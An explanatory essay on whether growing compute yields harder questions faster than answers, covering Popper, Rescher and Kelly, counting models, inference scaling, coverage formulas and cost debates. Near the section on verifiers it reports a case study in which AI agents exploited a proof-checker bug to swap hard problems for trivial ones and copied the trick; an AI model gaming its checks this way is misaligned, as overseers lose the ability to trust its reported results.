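# Does growing compute produce harder questions faster than answers? The limits to scaling AI reasoning

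## The claim that answering questions raises harder ones

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) has depended heavily on compute, the computing power that developers use to build and run their systems. The supply of compute has grown severalfold a year for about a decade, and much of the debate about AI's future concerns whether further growth will keep producing new abilities and new answers to scientific questions. One argument for doubt is that, in science generally, every answer raises further, harder questions. If that is right, more compute would produce more answers but also widen the gap between what people ask and what they know.

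The argument about compute extends this older claim about science, with computers taking the place of telescopes, microscopes and particle accelerators. Its support comes mostly from the history of science and very little from AI. Whether it implies any limit to AI depends on which version of the older claim is true, and the best-known writers on the subject held quite different versions.

### Popper, Rescher and Kelly

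Immanuel Kant made the point in the eighteenth century. In a passage that Younis (2010) quotes, he wrote that experience, "in answering questions, refers us further and further back", and so never fully satisfies reason. The philosopher of science Karl Popper later built the idea into a schema for the growth of knowledge. Popper (1968), in *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, wrote it as

P1 → TT → EE → P2

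In Popper's schema, an inquirer starts from a problem (P1) and proposes a tentative theory (TT), which may be partly or wholly mistaken. In the next step, error elimination (EE), critics argue against the theory or experimenters test it. This work produces a new problem (P2). If the critics find a contradiction, for instance, the new problem is how to remove it. Popper called the schema "somewhat oversimplified".

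Popper's standard example was arithmetic. In his view, people invented the sequence of natural numbers, and the primes and the difference between odd and even followed as unintended consequences. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, is therefore a problem about something humans made but cannot control. Work on such problems leads mathematicians to new constructions, such as Popper's example of recursive functions (functions that a fixed procedure can compute step by step), and each construction brings unexpected problems of its own.

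Popper did not quantify any of this. His notation has one new problem per cycle, and he did not say that the new problem, P2, is harder than the original, P1. He also thought this cycle brings theories closer to the truth, so he saw new problems as part of progress rather than an argument against it.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued that answers raise new questions by supplying the presuppositions those questions need. Rescher's *Question Dynamics* borrows an example from the philosopher R. G. Collingwood, in which nobody can profitably ask whether Smith has stopped beating his wife before settling whether he has a wife and whether he ever beat her. First Things' *What Science Cannot Know* quotes another example from Rescher's book *Unknowability*, in which the ancient Romans could predict nothing about the electronic computer's effects on society because they had no concept of one.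 Rescher credited Kant with the principle that answers raise new questions, and did so again in *A paradox of cognition* (2014). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, he held that each newly answered question adds a presupposition for at least one more open question, and concluded that scientific inquiry will never end.

Kevin Kelly, a technology writer associated with *Wired* magazine, made the boldest version of the claim in *The Expansion of Ignorance*, an undated essay on his blog The Technium. He argues that every answer raises at least two new questions, so questions grow "exponentially faster" than answers. He defines our ignorance as the gap between the two and concludes that science "chiefly expands our ignorance rather than our knowledge". This happens even though knowledge, by his "rough metric", is itself growing exponentially. He and the economist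 Hal Varian calculated that information grows 66% a year, against about 7% for manufactured goods such as paper or concrete, and scientific articles and patent applications have also multiplied. Kelly also discussed the opposing thesis, from the journalist John Horgan's *The End of Science*, that the great discoveries were largely over, in *Wired*'s *What We Don't Know* (2010). He expects no reversal in the growth of ignorance, and he names artificial intelligence, controlled fusion and quantum computing among the tools that will raise thousands of huge new questions.

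Kelly (2017) made AI central to the argument in *With AI, Answers Are Cheap, But Questions Are The Future*, adding that machines would make answers almost effortless to get and good questions valuable. He described assistants like Siri and Alexa, which retrieve answers that somebody already has and so open few new questions for science as a whole. His argument is stronger for a system that finds answers nobody had before, since only those change what people are able to ask.

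### Three readings of the claim

"Every answer raises harder questions" can mean at least three things. It can mean that the number of open questions grows, that the remaining questions are harder than the ones already answered, or that the compute needed to answer the next question grows faster than the compute available.

None of these follows from the others. A zoologist who discovers a new beetle can ask what it eats, where it breeds and what preys on it, so the list of open questions gets longer while the questions stay routine. In a crossword, the unsolved clues become fewer, but the last ones left are usually the hardest. A steep rise in price need not stop a buyer whose income rises faster.

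Progress would halt only if the cost reading were true. If only the counting reading is true, researchers face a growing list of questions but could still answer more of them every year. If the difficulty reading is also true, each answer takes better methods or more effort than the last, and the outcome depends on how fast methods improve and effort grows. Kelly's evidence is almost entirely about the counting reading, so it makes sense to test that one first.

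### A counting model

Suppose that Q0 questions are open at the start, and that each answer closes one question and opens b new ones. After A answers,

open questions = Q0 + (b − 1)A

questions posed so far = Q0 + bA

share answered = A / (Q0 + bA)

For b of 1 or more, the answered share tends to 1/b as A grows, because the starting stock Q0 matters less and less. The number of open questions is what Kelly calls "ignorance", which Torres spells out as the questions people have posed minus the answers they have given. The table shows the case where Q0 is 100.

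| New questions per answer (b) | Open after 100 answers | Open after 10,000 answers | Share answered after 10,000 | Limit of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 99.0% | 100% |
| 2 | 200 | 10,100 | 49.8% | 50% |
| 3 | 300 | 20,100 | 33.2% | 33.3% |

If b is below 1, the questions run out. With b at one half, 100 starting questions are gone after 200 answers.

Rescher's minimum of one new question per answer is enough to support his conclusion that science never ends, since the stock of open questions never shrinks. Yet the share of questions with an answer then approaches 100%. With Kelly's figure of two, ignorance grows without end, but the share answered still rises, from a third after 100 answers towards a half. In a talk, *Science is expanding our ignorance, not answers*, Kelly speaks of two or three new questions per answer. At three, open questions outnumber answered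 ones by two to one. That would justify his saying that science chiefly expands ignorance, but the ratio does not get worse as science advances.

His stronger statement, that questions grow exponentially faster than answers, requires b to rise. If b is constant and answers grow by some percentage a year, the questions posed soon grow by the same percentage. The gap between them then grows exponentially too, as Kelly says, but at the same rate as knowledge. Suppose instead that the number of answers doubles every ten years and the number of questions every five. Questions then grow as the square of answers, so b has to double each time the stock of answers doubles. If the thousandth answer opened two questions, the millionth would need to open two thousand, and the share of questions answered would fall towards zero.

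Kelly offers no evidence that b behaves like this. His statistics on papers and patents measure output, a proxy for answers, and he has no matching series for questions. He relies on the example that 96% of the matter and energy in the universe is "dark", meaning of unknown kind. That figure describes the universe's contents and can't be converted into a ratio of questions to answers. Astronomers also needed much successful physics to arrive at it.

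A backlog can also keep growing while every question eventually gets an answer. Suppose b is 2 and researchers answer questions in the order they are posed. A question that comes up after the thousandth answer has about a thousand others ahead of it, so its turn comes around the two-thousandth answer. If science doubles its stock of answers every ten years, the wait is about ten years, however long the queue becomes. If answers arrive at a constant rate instead, the wait grows without limit for later questions, but each one still gets its turn. Simply Charly's *The Limits of Science*, a review of Rescher's book of the same name, also points out that more questions at each stage need not mean that some question never gets an answer.

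### What counts as one question

The model's weakest point is its assumption that people can count questions. Goldbach's conjecture counts as one question if all even numbers are taken together and as infinitely many if each is taken separately, though a single proof would settle them all. A historian who wanted to measure b for the discovery of DNA's structure would face the same choice at every step. For example, "how do cells read the genetic code?" could count as one question or as 64, one for each three-letter word in the code.

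There is no agreed unit for counting questions, and the choice of unit can push b above or below 1. Answers can also remove questions without answering them, and a count of new questions would have to subtract those. By Rescher's own account of presuppositions, the question of whether Smith still beats his wife no longer arises once we learn that he never had one. Similarly, when physicists gave up the idea of an ether that carries light waves, they also dropped questions about its stiffness and density.

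The claim that "every answer breeds two questions" is hard to treat as a measurement because science at large has no fixed list of questions to count. Counting makes sense for an examination or a published set of conjectures, where somebody has already chosen the units. The claim is still a fair description of what working scientists often experience, and the model is useful for showing what would and would not follow if the claim were literally true.

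### Harder questions, and Deutsch's reply

The model also unrealistically assumes that researchers take questions from the queue in order. In practice they pick the ones that look soluble, so the remaining questions get harder on average even if b is zero and no answer opens a new question. This selection effect, which is different from the mechanism Popper and Rescher described, could explain much of the impression that science is running into harder problems.

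It is less clear whether new questions are harder than the ones that led to them. Questions about the natural numbers include hard ones, such as Goldbach's conjecture, and easy ones, such as whether 1,968 is even. New instruments often open fields in which the first questions are easy because nobody has looked before. Mathematicians can prove that harder questions always exist for any computer, but the proofs do not imply that the next question a scientist asks will be one of them.

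Difficulty also depends on the tools available. Popper mentioned tables of logarithms to fifty decimal places, which a computer might calculate and print. The work would take a person with a pencil years, but a machine can do it with almost no effort. In the same lecture, he used Fermat's last theorem as an example of a statement that nobody had proved and that might be undecidable, meaning that it could be neither proved nor disproved. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995.

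The physicist David Deutsch, who builds on Popper, accepts that problems never end but is optimistic about it. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he argues that although problems are inevitable, no particular problem is, and none will ever be an impassable barrier, because only the laws of physics limit what people can do with the right knowledge. He repeated the point in an interview with Horgan, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*. In a passage reprinted in the blog post *on importance of problems* (2023), he uses "problem" to include any gap or inconsistency in knowledge that people want to fix, and adds that without problems there would be no creative thought. People's aims improve along with their means. A doctor who can cure an infection now has to worry about bacteria that resist the drug, but would still prefer that problem to the old one.

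This is a good reply to Kelly, because a larger stock of open questions may only show that people know enough to ask them. Kelly's word "ignorance" does not distinguish questions nobody can yet answer from questions nobody could yet pose. Deutsch's optimism gets some further support from the idea that nobody can identify specific scientific questions that will never be answered, which Raleigh, in *What can We Know about Unanswerable Questions?*, traces to Charles Sanders Peirce and Rescher. This does not guarantee an answer, but it makes it risky to dismiss any particular question as unanswerable.

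Deutsch's argument is only about what is possible, though, so it doesn't rule out the cost reading. A problem can be solvable under the laws of physics and still require more computation than anyone will ever be able to pay for.

### Compute and the price of the next answer

Applying the cost reading to AI requires knowing what the money buys. The systems in question are mostly language models, programs that developers train on large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Training compute is the computation used to make a model. Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the computation a finished model uses to work on a question. Reasoning models have shifted the balance between the two. These are language models trained by reinforcement learning (a method that rewards successful attempts) to write out long intermediate steps before they answer. Longer working uses more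 inference compute, so a user can spend more on a hard question than on an easy one.

A proposed answer is worth little until a verifier has checked it. The verifier can be a program that checks formal proofs, a suite of software tests, another model or a person. In Popper's schema, the model produces the tentative theory and the verifier carries out the error elimination. Popper would not have objected to a machine producing the theory, since he counted the printed logarithm tables as objective knowledge even if no human ever read them. But for science he wanted error elimination to involve conscious criticism, so a cycle that runs from problem to problem without people goes beyond anything he described.

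Better algorithms, as well as better hardware, make answers cheaper, because they reach the same result with less computation. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by these gains in efficiency. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that each year compute per dollar grows about 1.5 times, investment 2.5 times and algorithmic efficiency at least 3 times. Together, these increase effective compute roughly tenfold a year, while the physical compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. Genewein and colleagues warn that each factor is uncertain and that the errors compound.

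Now suppose that each new answer takes twice as much compute as the one before. This is a case of logarithmic returns, in which each equal step of progress requires multiplying the input by a constant factor. Rescher proposed a law of this form for scientific knowledge in general. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it doubles about 3.3 times a year, so answers arrive at a steady rate of about 3.3 a year. If investment stopped growing and only hardware and algorithms improved, at a combined fourfold a year, the rate would drop to two answers a year. If compute stopped growing, every answer would take twice as long as the last, and progress would soon be imperceptible.

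If harder questions are those that take more compute to answer, the claim therefore requires the compute needed per answer to grow faster than the compute available, not merely to rise. This could happen because the factor between one answer and the next keeps increasing, or because growth in available compute stops. Genewein and colleagues describe the same race for technology in general, with AI's contribution to research and the effort that research demands both growing exponentially. A small difference between the two rates decides the long-run outcome, but they caution that it is hard to measure at the start, when the curves are still close together.

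## What extra inference compute buys

How fast the compute needed per answer rises depends partly on how much extra compute improves a trained model's success rate. Inference scaling means using more inference compute on a question to raise a model's chance of answering it correctly. Researchers usually measure this compute in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes, because each token takes computation to process.

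### Ways to spend more on one question

The simplest way to use extra inference compute is to let the model write out its reasoning before it answers. Each step it writes becomes part of the text it uses to predict the next step. In a long multiplication, for example, the model can write down partial products, add them up and correct mistakes, whereas if it had to answer immediately, it would need to get the first digit right without any working.

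*Are More Tokens Rational?* (Hu, Roshan and Varma, 2026) measured the length of such chains on a logic puzzle. The model reads a list of trials and works out which two of several variables determine the outcome. As the number of variables rose from 3 to 16, the number of possible pairs rose from 3 to 120, but the models' output grew only about linearly with the number of variables. R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, stayed close to perfect accuracy. The accuracy of a related model that had to answer without any working soon fell towards chance or zero.

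A user can also run the model many times on the same question. The software picks each token partly at random, so independent attempts can take different routes. A verifier then looks for a correct answer among them. All the attempts can run at once, so a thousand need not take longer than one. The drawback is that the model can't use the mistakes in one attempt to improve another.

Guided search is more selective. The model proposes several possible next steps, a scoring program (often another model) rates each partial solution, and the system uses most of its remaining compute on the promising ones. In the tree-search version that Hu and colleagues describe, the system looks several steps ahead and goes back to an earlier point when a branch fails. Guided search avoids wasting compute on hopeless attempts, but an inaccurate rating can lead the system to drop one that would have worked.

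Developers can also run a group of agents, which are models that act in steps and use tools such as a command line or a web browser. One agent might divide a large task into parts, hand them to others and assemble the results. Agents can save each other work by sharing what they find, which isn't possible with independent attempts. But they use tokens to read each other's messages, and one agent's error can mislead the rest.

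### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Independent attempts are the easiest method to analyse. Suppose that a model has a probability p of solving a problem each time it tries. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one of them succeeds, which researchers call coverage or pass@k, is therefore

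coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts on average (p = 0.001), the probability that its first 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^1000, or about 37%, so coverage is 63%. To reach 99%, the chance that every attempt fails has to fall to 1%, which takes k = ln 0.01 / ln 0.999, or about 4,600 attempts. For small p this number is close to 4.6/p, so a problem with p = 0.0001 needs about 46,000 attempts.

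On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails falls exponentially with the number of attempts. If p, the chance that one attempt succeeds, is 0.001, then about 2,300 more attempts divide the chance of failure by ten. If p is zero, more attempts don't help.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from software projects, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% with one attempt. On mathematics problems, a very small model, Pythia-160M, went from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. But none of the Pythia models solved any problems from a set of competitive programming tasks, at any number of attempts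 tested.

Repeated attempts could also save money. Five attempts with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% of the software issues for about $11, while one attempt with OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. In this case, test suites identified the correct programs. Without a good verifier, a user may not be able to tell which attempt is correct, so coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solves, is only an upper limit on the share for which the user gets a correct answer.

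*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024), published a month after Brown and colleagues' paper, examined how to divide a fixed amount of inference compute between methods. It found that the best method depends on how hard the question is for the model. Choosing the method by difficulty made inference compute more than four times as efficient as sampling many answers and keeping the one that scores best. With equal total computation, a small model could beat one 14 times larger, but only on problems where the small model already had a reasonable success rate. Extra inference was therefore a good substitute for a bigger model when p was moderate, but these results give no reason to expect the same when p is close to zero.

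A follow-up from February 2025, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, reported that a model with one billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) could beat one with 405 billion on a mathematics test if researchers chose the method well. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared methods on eight open models and found that none always won, although the best achievable result rose steadily with the amount of compute. The larger change since 2024 is that reasoning models now do much of the searching inside a single long chain of reasoning, where they can detect a mistake and try another approach.

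### Why a set of problems improves more slowly than each problem in it

The formula implies that failures on each problem fall exponentially with the number of attempts, but Brown and colleagues found that success across a whole benchmark improved much more slowly. It roughly followed a power law, in which multiplying the attempts by ten divides the shortfall by a constant factor.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained this by how p varies between problems. After k attempts, a model has probably solved the problems with p well above 1/k and few of those with p well below it, so the share still unsolved is close to the share with p below about 1/k. Because the easy problems are solved early, the average comes to depend on how many very hard ones the set contains.

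The calculation is short. If f(p) describes how the values of p are distributed across the problems, then

unsolved share = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

When k is large, only small values of p matter, and for those (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp). Suppose that near zero f(p) behaves like C·p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants. Then

unsolved share ≈ C ∫₀^∞ p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = C·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

Here Γ is the gamma function, and Γ(b) is a constant for fixed b. The exponentials add up to a power law. A smaller b means that more of the problems are nearly impossible for the model and that progress is slower. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, a power law in k can arise only from this kind of distribution. They checked this account against Brown and colleagues' data for Pythia models on 128 mathematics problems, and found that improvement was exponential on individual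 problems but followed a power law on average.

The table compares a single problem with an invented set of problems in which b is one half. In this set, one problem in ten has p below 1%, and one in a hundred has p below 0.01%.

| Attempts (k) | Chance that one problem with p = 0.001 is still unsolved | Share of the set still unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | 2.8% |
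| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.89% |
| 100,000 | practically zero | 0.28% |

Halving the number of unsolved problems in this set always takes four times as many attempts. Even though nobody has added new questions, the remaining ones get harder and take more attempts to solve, because the easier ones tend to be solved first. The same selection effect occurs when scientists answer the easy questions first.

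*Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that failures fall faster than any power law if problems with a p near zero are rare enough. It is hard to tell whether a given benchmark meets this condition, because after 1,000 failures a problem with a p of one in a million looks the same as one with a p of zero. Schaeffer and colleagues deal with this by fitting a curve to the distribution of p. In their tests on synthetic data, this predicted the exponent far more accurately than fitting the coverage curve directly. However, *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) cautions that even with an unlimited supply of problems, the data alone cannot determine coverage beyond the number of attempts run. A forecast for a million attempts from a test with a thousand therefore depends on the curve the researchers assumed.

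### Straight lines on a logarithmic axis

When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it published a chart of the model's scores on a mathematics competition against inference compute. The scores rose in almost a straight line. The horizontal axis was logarithmic, though, so each equal step along it multiplied the compute by the same factor. A straight line on such a chart has the form

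score = s + m·log₁₀(compute)

where s and m are constants. These are logarithmic returns: every further m points on the test require ten times the compute.

In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord observes that multiplying inference compute by 100 often raises a score from about 20% to about 80%, which makes m about 30. If a score of 20% costs $1 per question, then 50% costs $10 and 80% costs $100. The first 30 points of improvement add $9 to the price and the next 30 add $90. The line has to bend before it reaches 100%, so the full curve is S-shaped. Ord notes that some models level off much earlier.

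Repeated attempts can produce the same shape if the values of p are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. Each tenfold increase in attempts then makes an equal share of the problems likely to be solved, so coverage rises in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of attempts. The power law applies as coverage nears 100% and only the hardest problems remain.

In *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Ord argued that many people had misread these charts as signs of rapid progress. He expected brute force to need exponentially more compute too, and o1's curve looked much like those Brown and colleagues got from repeated attempts. He guessed that o1 was doing better than brute force but thought the chart provided little evidence of this. A new model that shifts the line to the left reduces the compute needed for every score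 by a constant factor. He would have been more impressed by a higher ceiling or a steeper line, as when alpha-beta pruning, a method for skipping useless branches in game-playing programs, halves the exponent in the compute required.

Ord's example was o1's successor, o3, on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that people find easy. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 88% at its most expensive setting, which used over 1,000 times as much compute as the cheap version of o1. Ord put the cost of that setting at about $3,000 per puzzle, for work that an untrained person would do for $3. By April 2025, the published estimate for o3's cheaper setting had risen from $20 to $200 per puzzle, and Ord (2025) presumed that the cost of the expensive setting had risen to $30,000.

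### Ord's case that these gains are hard to repeat

A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for inference every time someone asks a question. It therefore matters how much of the recent progress came from each. Ord tried to separate the two contributions in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), using Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model from Anthropic, and the earlier model from which he assumed Anthropic had built it. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the length of its output and measured how far the older model fell below that line. He attributed this gap to better reasoning at a fixed length, and the rest of the improvement to longer output.

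| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer output | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (mathematics) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest chains used up to 30 times as many tokens. Reinforcement learning was still essential because it taught the model to use long chains, but much of the extra compute was spent later, each time the model answered a question. The evidence covers only one pair of models, and Ord acknowledged that outsiders could not easily run the same test on later models.

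Ord concluded that much of the future growth would have to come from inference, because further reinforcement learning was becoming too expensive. The cost of hiring a person limits this growth. If a model does a job for $1 of compute and a person charges $100, users can multiply the compute by 100 only once before the person becomes the cheaper choice. By Ord's rule of thumb, that increase would raise the model's score on some test from 20% to 80%. To repeat the gain on a harder test, users would need cheaper compute, a better model or a job worth far more than $100.

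Ord then looked for signs that AI agents were approaching this ceiling. METR, which measures how well AI carries out long tasks, reports each model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord divided the cost of a task at that horizon by its length to get an "hourly" cost, and read the cost of shorter tasks off a METR chart. At their cheapest, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost much more near their limits. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost roughly 25 times as much.

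Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this "moderate evidence" that even the hourly costs were rising exponentially. He inferred from this that part of the growth in time horizons came from spending that could not continue. He had only a handful of models, and he suspected that METR's provisional prices for OpenAI's models were several times too high. The doubt about prices weakens the comparison with human wages, but a uniform price correction would not change the steep rise within GPT-5's own curve.

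### Epoch AI's reply and Greenblatt's distinction

The research institute Epoch AI responded in February 2026 with *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* It agreed that new abilities often come with high inference costs, but argued that the cost of any given ability soon falls. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Even with GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

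Epoch AI estimated that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of "very roughly" five to ten a year. It falls because developers train small models to imitate the reasoning of large ones, teach models to reason more concisely and run them more efficiently, and because hardware gets cheaper. Epoch warned that the small imitators are often more brittle than their scores suggest, so benchmarks may exaggerate the trend. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) used a larger set of prices and also found a remarkably fast fall in the price of a given benchmark score, but it has the same weakness of relying on benchmarks.

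At these rates, an answer that costs 100 times what is affordable today becomes affordable in two to three years. By Ord's rule of thumb, scores in the middle of a test's range would rise by about 20 to 30 points a year even on a constant budget.

Epoch AI's reply does not fully answer Ord because the two measure different things. The price of matching last year's best result can fall quickly while the price of achieving this year's best result keeps rising. In *Is a compute crunch coming*, Epoch AI expects that scarce computing power may make frontier systems more expensive for those who want them, while everyone else moves to smaller, cheaper models.

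A high price also matters less if the answer is valuable enough. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI scaling series*, a forum post, suggests that a $100,000 query might solve a research problem that a $100 query could not. In that case, the logarithmic curve for an average benchmark score would be a poor guide to what the money buys. The post's writer was unsure whether such thresholds are common, which is an empirical question.

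Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, makes a different objection in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. He points out that the cost of running a model can rise because it uses more compute on the same task or because it takes on a larger one. Suppose a person charges $120 for a one-hour task and a model does it for $12. If a better model does an eight-hour task for $96, the cost is eight times as high but still a tenth of what the person would charge. Developers can repeat that kind of progress without making models more expensive than people. If the model instead needs $60 for the one-hour task, it has lost much of its cost advantage. Greenblatt reserves the term inference scaling for this second case.

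He expects each model's cost to grow in proportion to the length of the task up to a point, after which further gains become much more expensive. Better models move that point to longer tasks. He suspected that most progress in 2025 came from this shift, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But his charts use invented data to illustrate the idea, so they do not test it.

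Ord's hourly cost is nearly the same measure as Greenblatt's fraction of human cost, so their disagreement is mostly about facts. Ord is right to worry if hourly costs at the frontier rise from one generation to the next, but if they stay flat, larger bills mainly reflect larger jobs. Ord's data suggest a rise, but they are too few and too uncertain to settle the question.

### Old and new models on the same budget

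Another way to separate the effect of better models from that of bigger compute budgets is to give old and new models the same budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison from the AI Security Institute, a UK government body that tests advanced AI. The main experiment ran five benchmarks on six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI. Existing data from two cybersecurity tests brought the total to 12 models.

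Each model made five separate runs at every task under each of two conditions, with a cap of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. When the text of a run grew too long, the software replaced the earlier parts with a summary so the model could continue. The model could submit up to 999 answers. After each submission, the system reported whether the answer was correct in one condition, and confirmed only that the answer was saved in the other.

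The table shows the average gain from raising the budget above the level evaluators typically use. The budget increases differ greatly in size, so the last column gives the gain per tenfold increase.

| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | about 12 |
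| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | about 0.1 |

TerminalBench's gain is small mostly because its budget increased only slightly, and all six models were still improving when they reached the cap. On HealthBench, by contrast, over 600 times the usual budget made almost no difference. None of the five benchmarks comes near Ord's rule of thumb of 30 points per tenfold increase, but many of these runs began from budgets that were already large. The FrontierMath figures are especially uncertain because they come from only 12 problems.

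The caps were even higher on the cybersecurity tests. All ten models that attempted a set of 71 hacking exercises were still solving more of them as their token use approached 50 million.

Newer models generally made better use of large budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones mostly kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if the model solved it in at least two of five runs. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks analysed this way, and they solved those tasks more reliably on most of the six. They also used significantly fewer tokens per solved task on four of the benchmarks, but not on FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam.

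The newer models did better with the same number of tokens, which is evidence against the view that recent progress comes only from using more tokens. The result also fits Ord's claim that much of what training adds is the ability to use long outputs well, since a test with a small token budget would miss part of the improvement. It doesn't settle the argument about money, because the study counted tokens and did not compare their price with human wages.

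McFadyen and colleagues used the same runs to compare one long run with ten independent runs that each got a tenth of the budget. Splitting the budget raised the average score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%, but on FrontierMath only from 62.5% to 65.3%. Newer models gained less from splitting on all five benchmarks. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long one.

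The coverage formula helps explain this if p depends on how much compute each attempt gets. If one long run solves a problem 60% of the time, ten short runs together do as well if each succeeds about 9% of the time. Splitting the budget hurts only if a short run succeeds less often than that, which may happen when the problem needs a long line of work that a short run can't finish.

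## Where extra inference compute stops helping

Extra attempts raise coverage (the share of problems that at least one attempt solves) as long as the model has some chance of success, but a user who wants one answer also has to pick out a correct attempt. On hard problems this can be harder than generating one, and extra attempts don't help with it unless the verifier is very accurate.

### Picking out the correct attempt

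Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. With 2,300 attempts, it has about a 90% chance of solving the problem at least once. On average, 2.3 of those attempts will be correct and nearly 2,298 will be wrong. If a verifier accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones, it will accept about 23 wrong answers along with the 2.3 correct ones. A user who picks an accepted answer at random will then be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

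More attempts don't improve these odds, because they add correct and wrong answers in the same proportion. If p is the chance that an attempt is correct and f is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, then

chance that an accepted answer is correct = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula, but p does. With f at 1%, the same verifier is excellent on easy problems and nearly useless on hard ones:

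| Chance that one attempt is correct (p) | Attempts needed for 90% coverage | Chance that an accepted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 99% |
| 10% | 22 | 92% |
| 1% | 230 | 50% |
| 0.1% | about 2,300 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 23,000 | 1% |

For 90% of accepted answers to be correct when p is 0.1%, the verifier could accept only about one in 9,000 wrong answers. Running the 1% verifier twice would be enough if its mistakes were independent, since only one wrong answer in 10,000 would pass both checks. But an argument with a well-hidden gap that gets past a model once will probably get past it again.

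A program that checks formal proofs comes close to f = 0, because it accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. With such a verifier, the share of problems solved nearly equals coverage. Test suites are less strict, since a faulty program can pass every test in the suite. A model that judges a diagnosis or a research plan has no fixed rules to apply, and it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer.

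A large search can also find flaws in the verifier. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. Others soon copied the trick, although some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. So a verifier's error rate on ordinary wrong answers may understate its error rate on the answers a large search produces.

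### Rating unfinished solutions

Guided search needs more from its scoring program, which has to rate solutions before they are complete. *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (Zhu and Lu, 2026) works out how accurate these ratings have to be for a method called sequential Monte Carlo. The system keeps a group of partial solutions, extends each by one step, and has a reward model (the scoring program) rate the results. It then copies the highly rated ones, drops most of the others, and repeats until the solutions are finished.

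A perfect reward model would rate a partial solution at the average rating of its possible next steps, weighted by how likely the language model is to take each one. The Bellman error measures how far a real reward model departs from this. Zhu and Lu proved that for reasoning T steps long, the computation needed grows polynomially in T instead of exponentially if the Bellman error is at most a constant divided by T. In the simplest version of the method it grows as T², so twice as many steps take about four times as much computation. They also proved that the computation can grow exponentially if the reward model is too inaccurate or if partial solutions aren't rated.

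Compound growth roughly explains why the limit is 1/T. Over 100 steps, errors of 1% a step compound to a factor of at most 1.01^100, or about 2.7, which a search can offset by keeping a few more candidates. Errors of 10% a step can compound to a factor of about 13,800.

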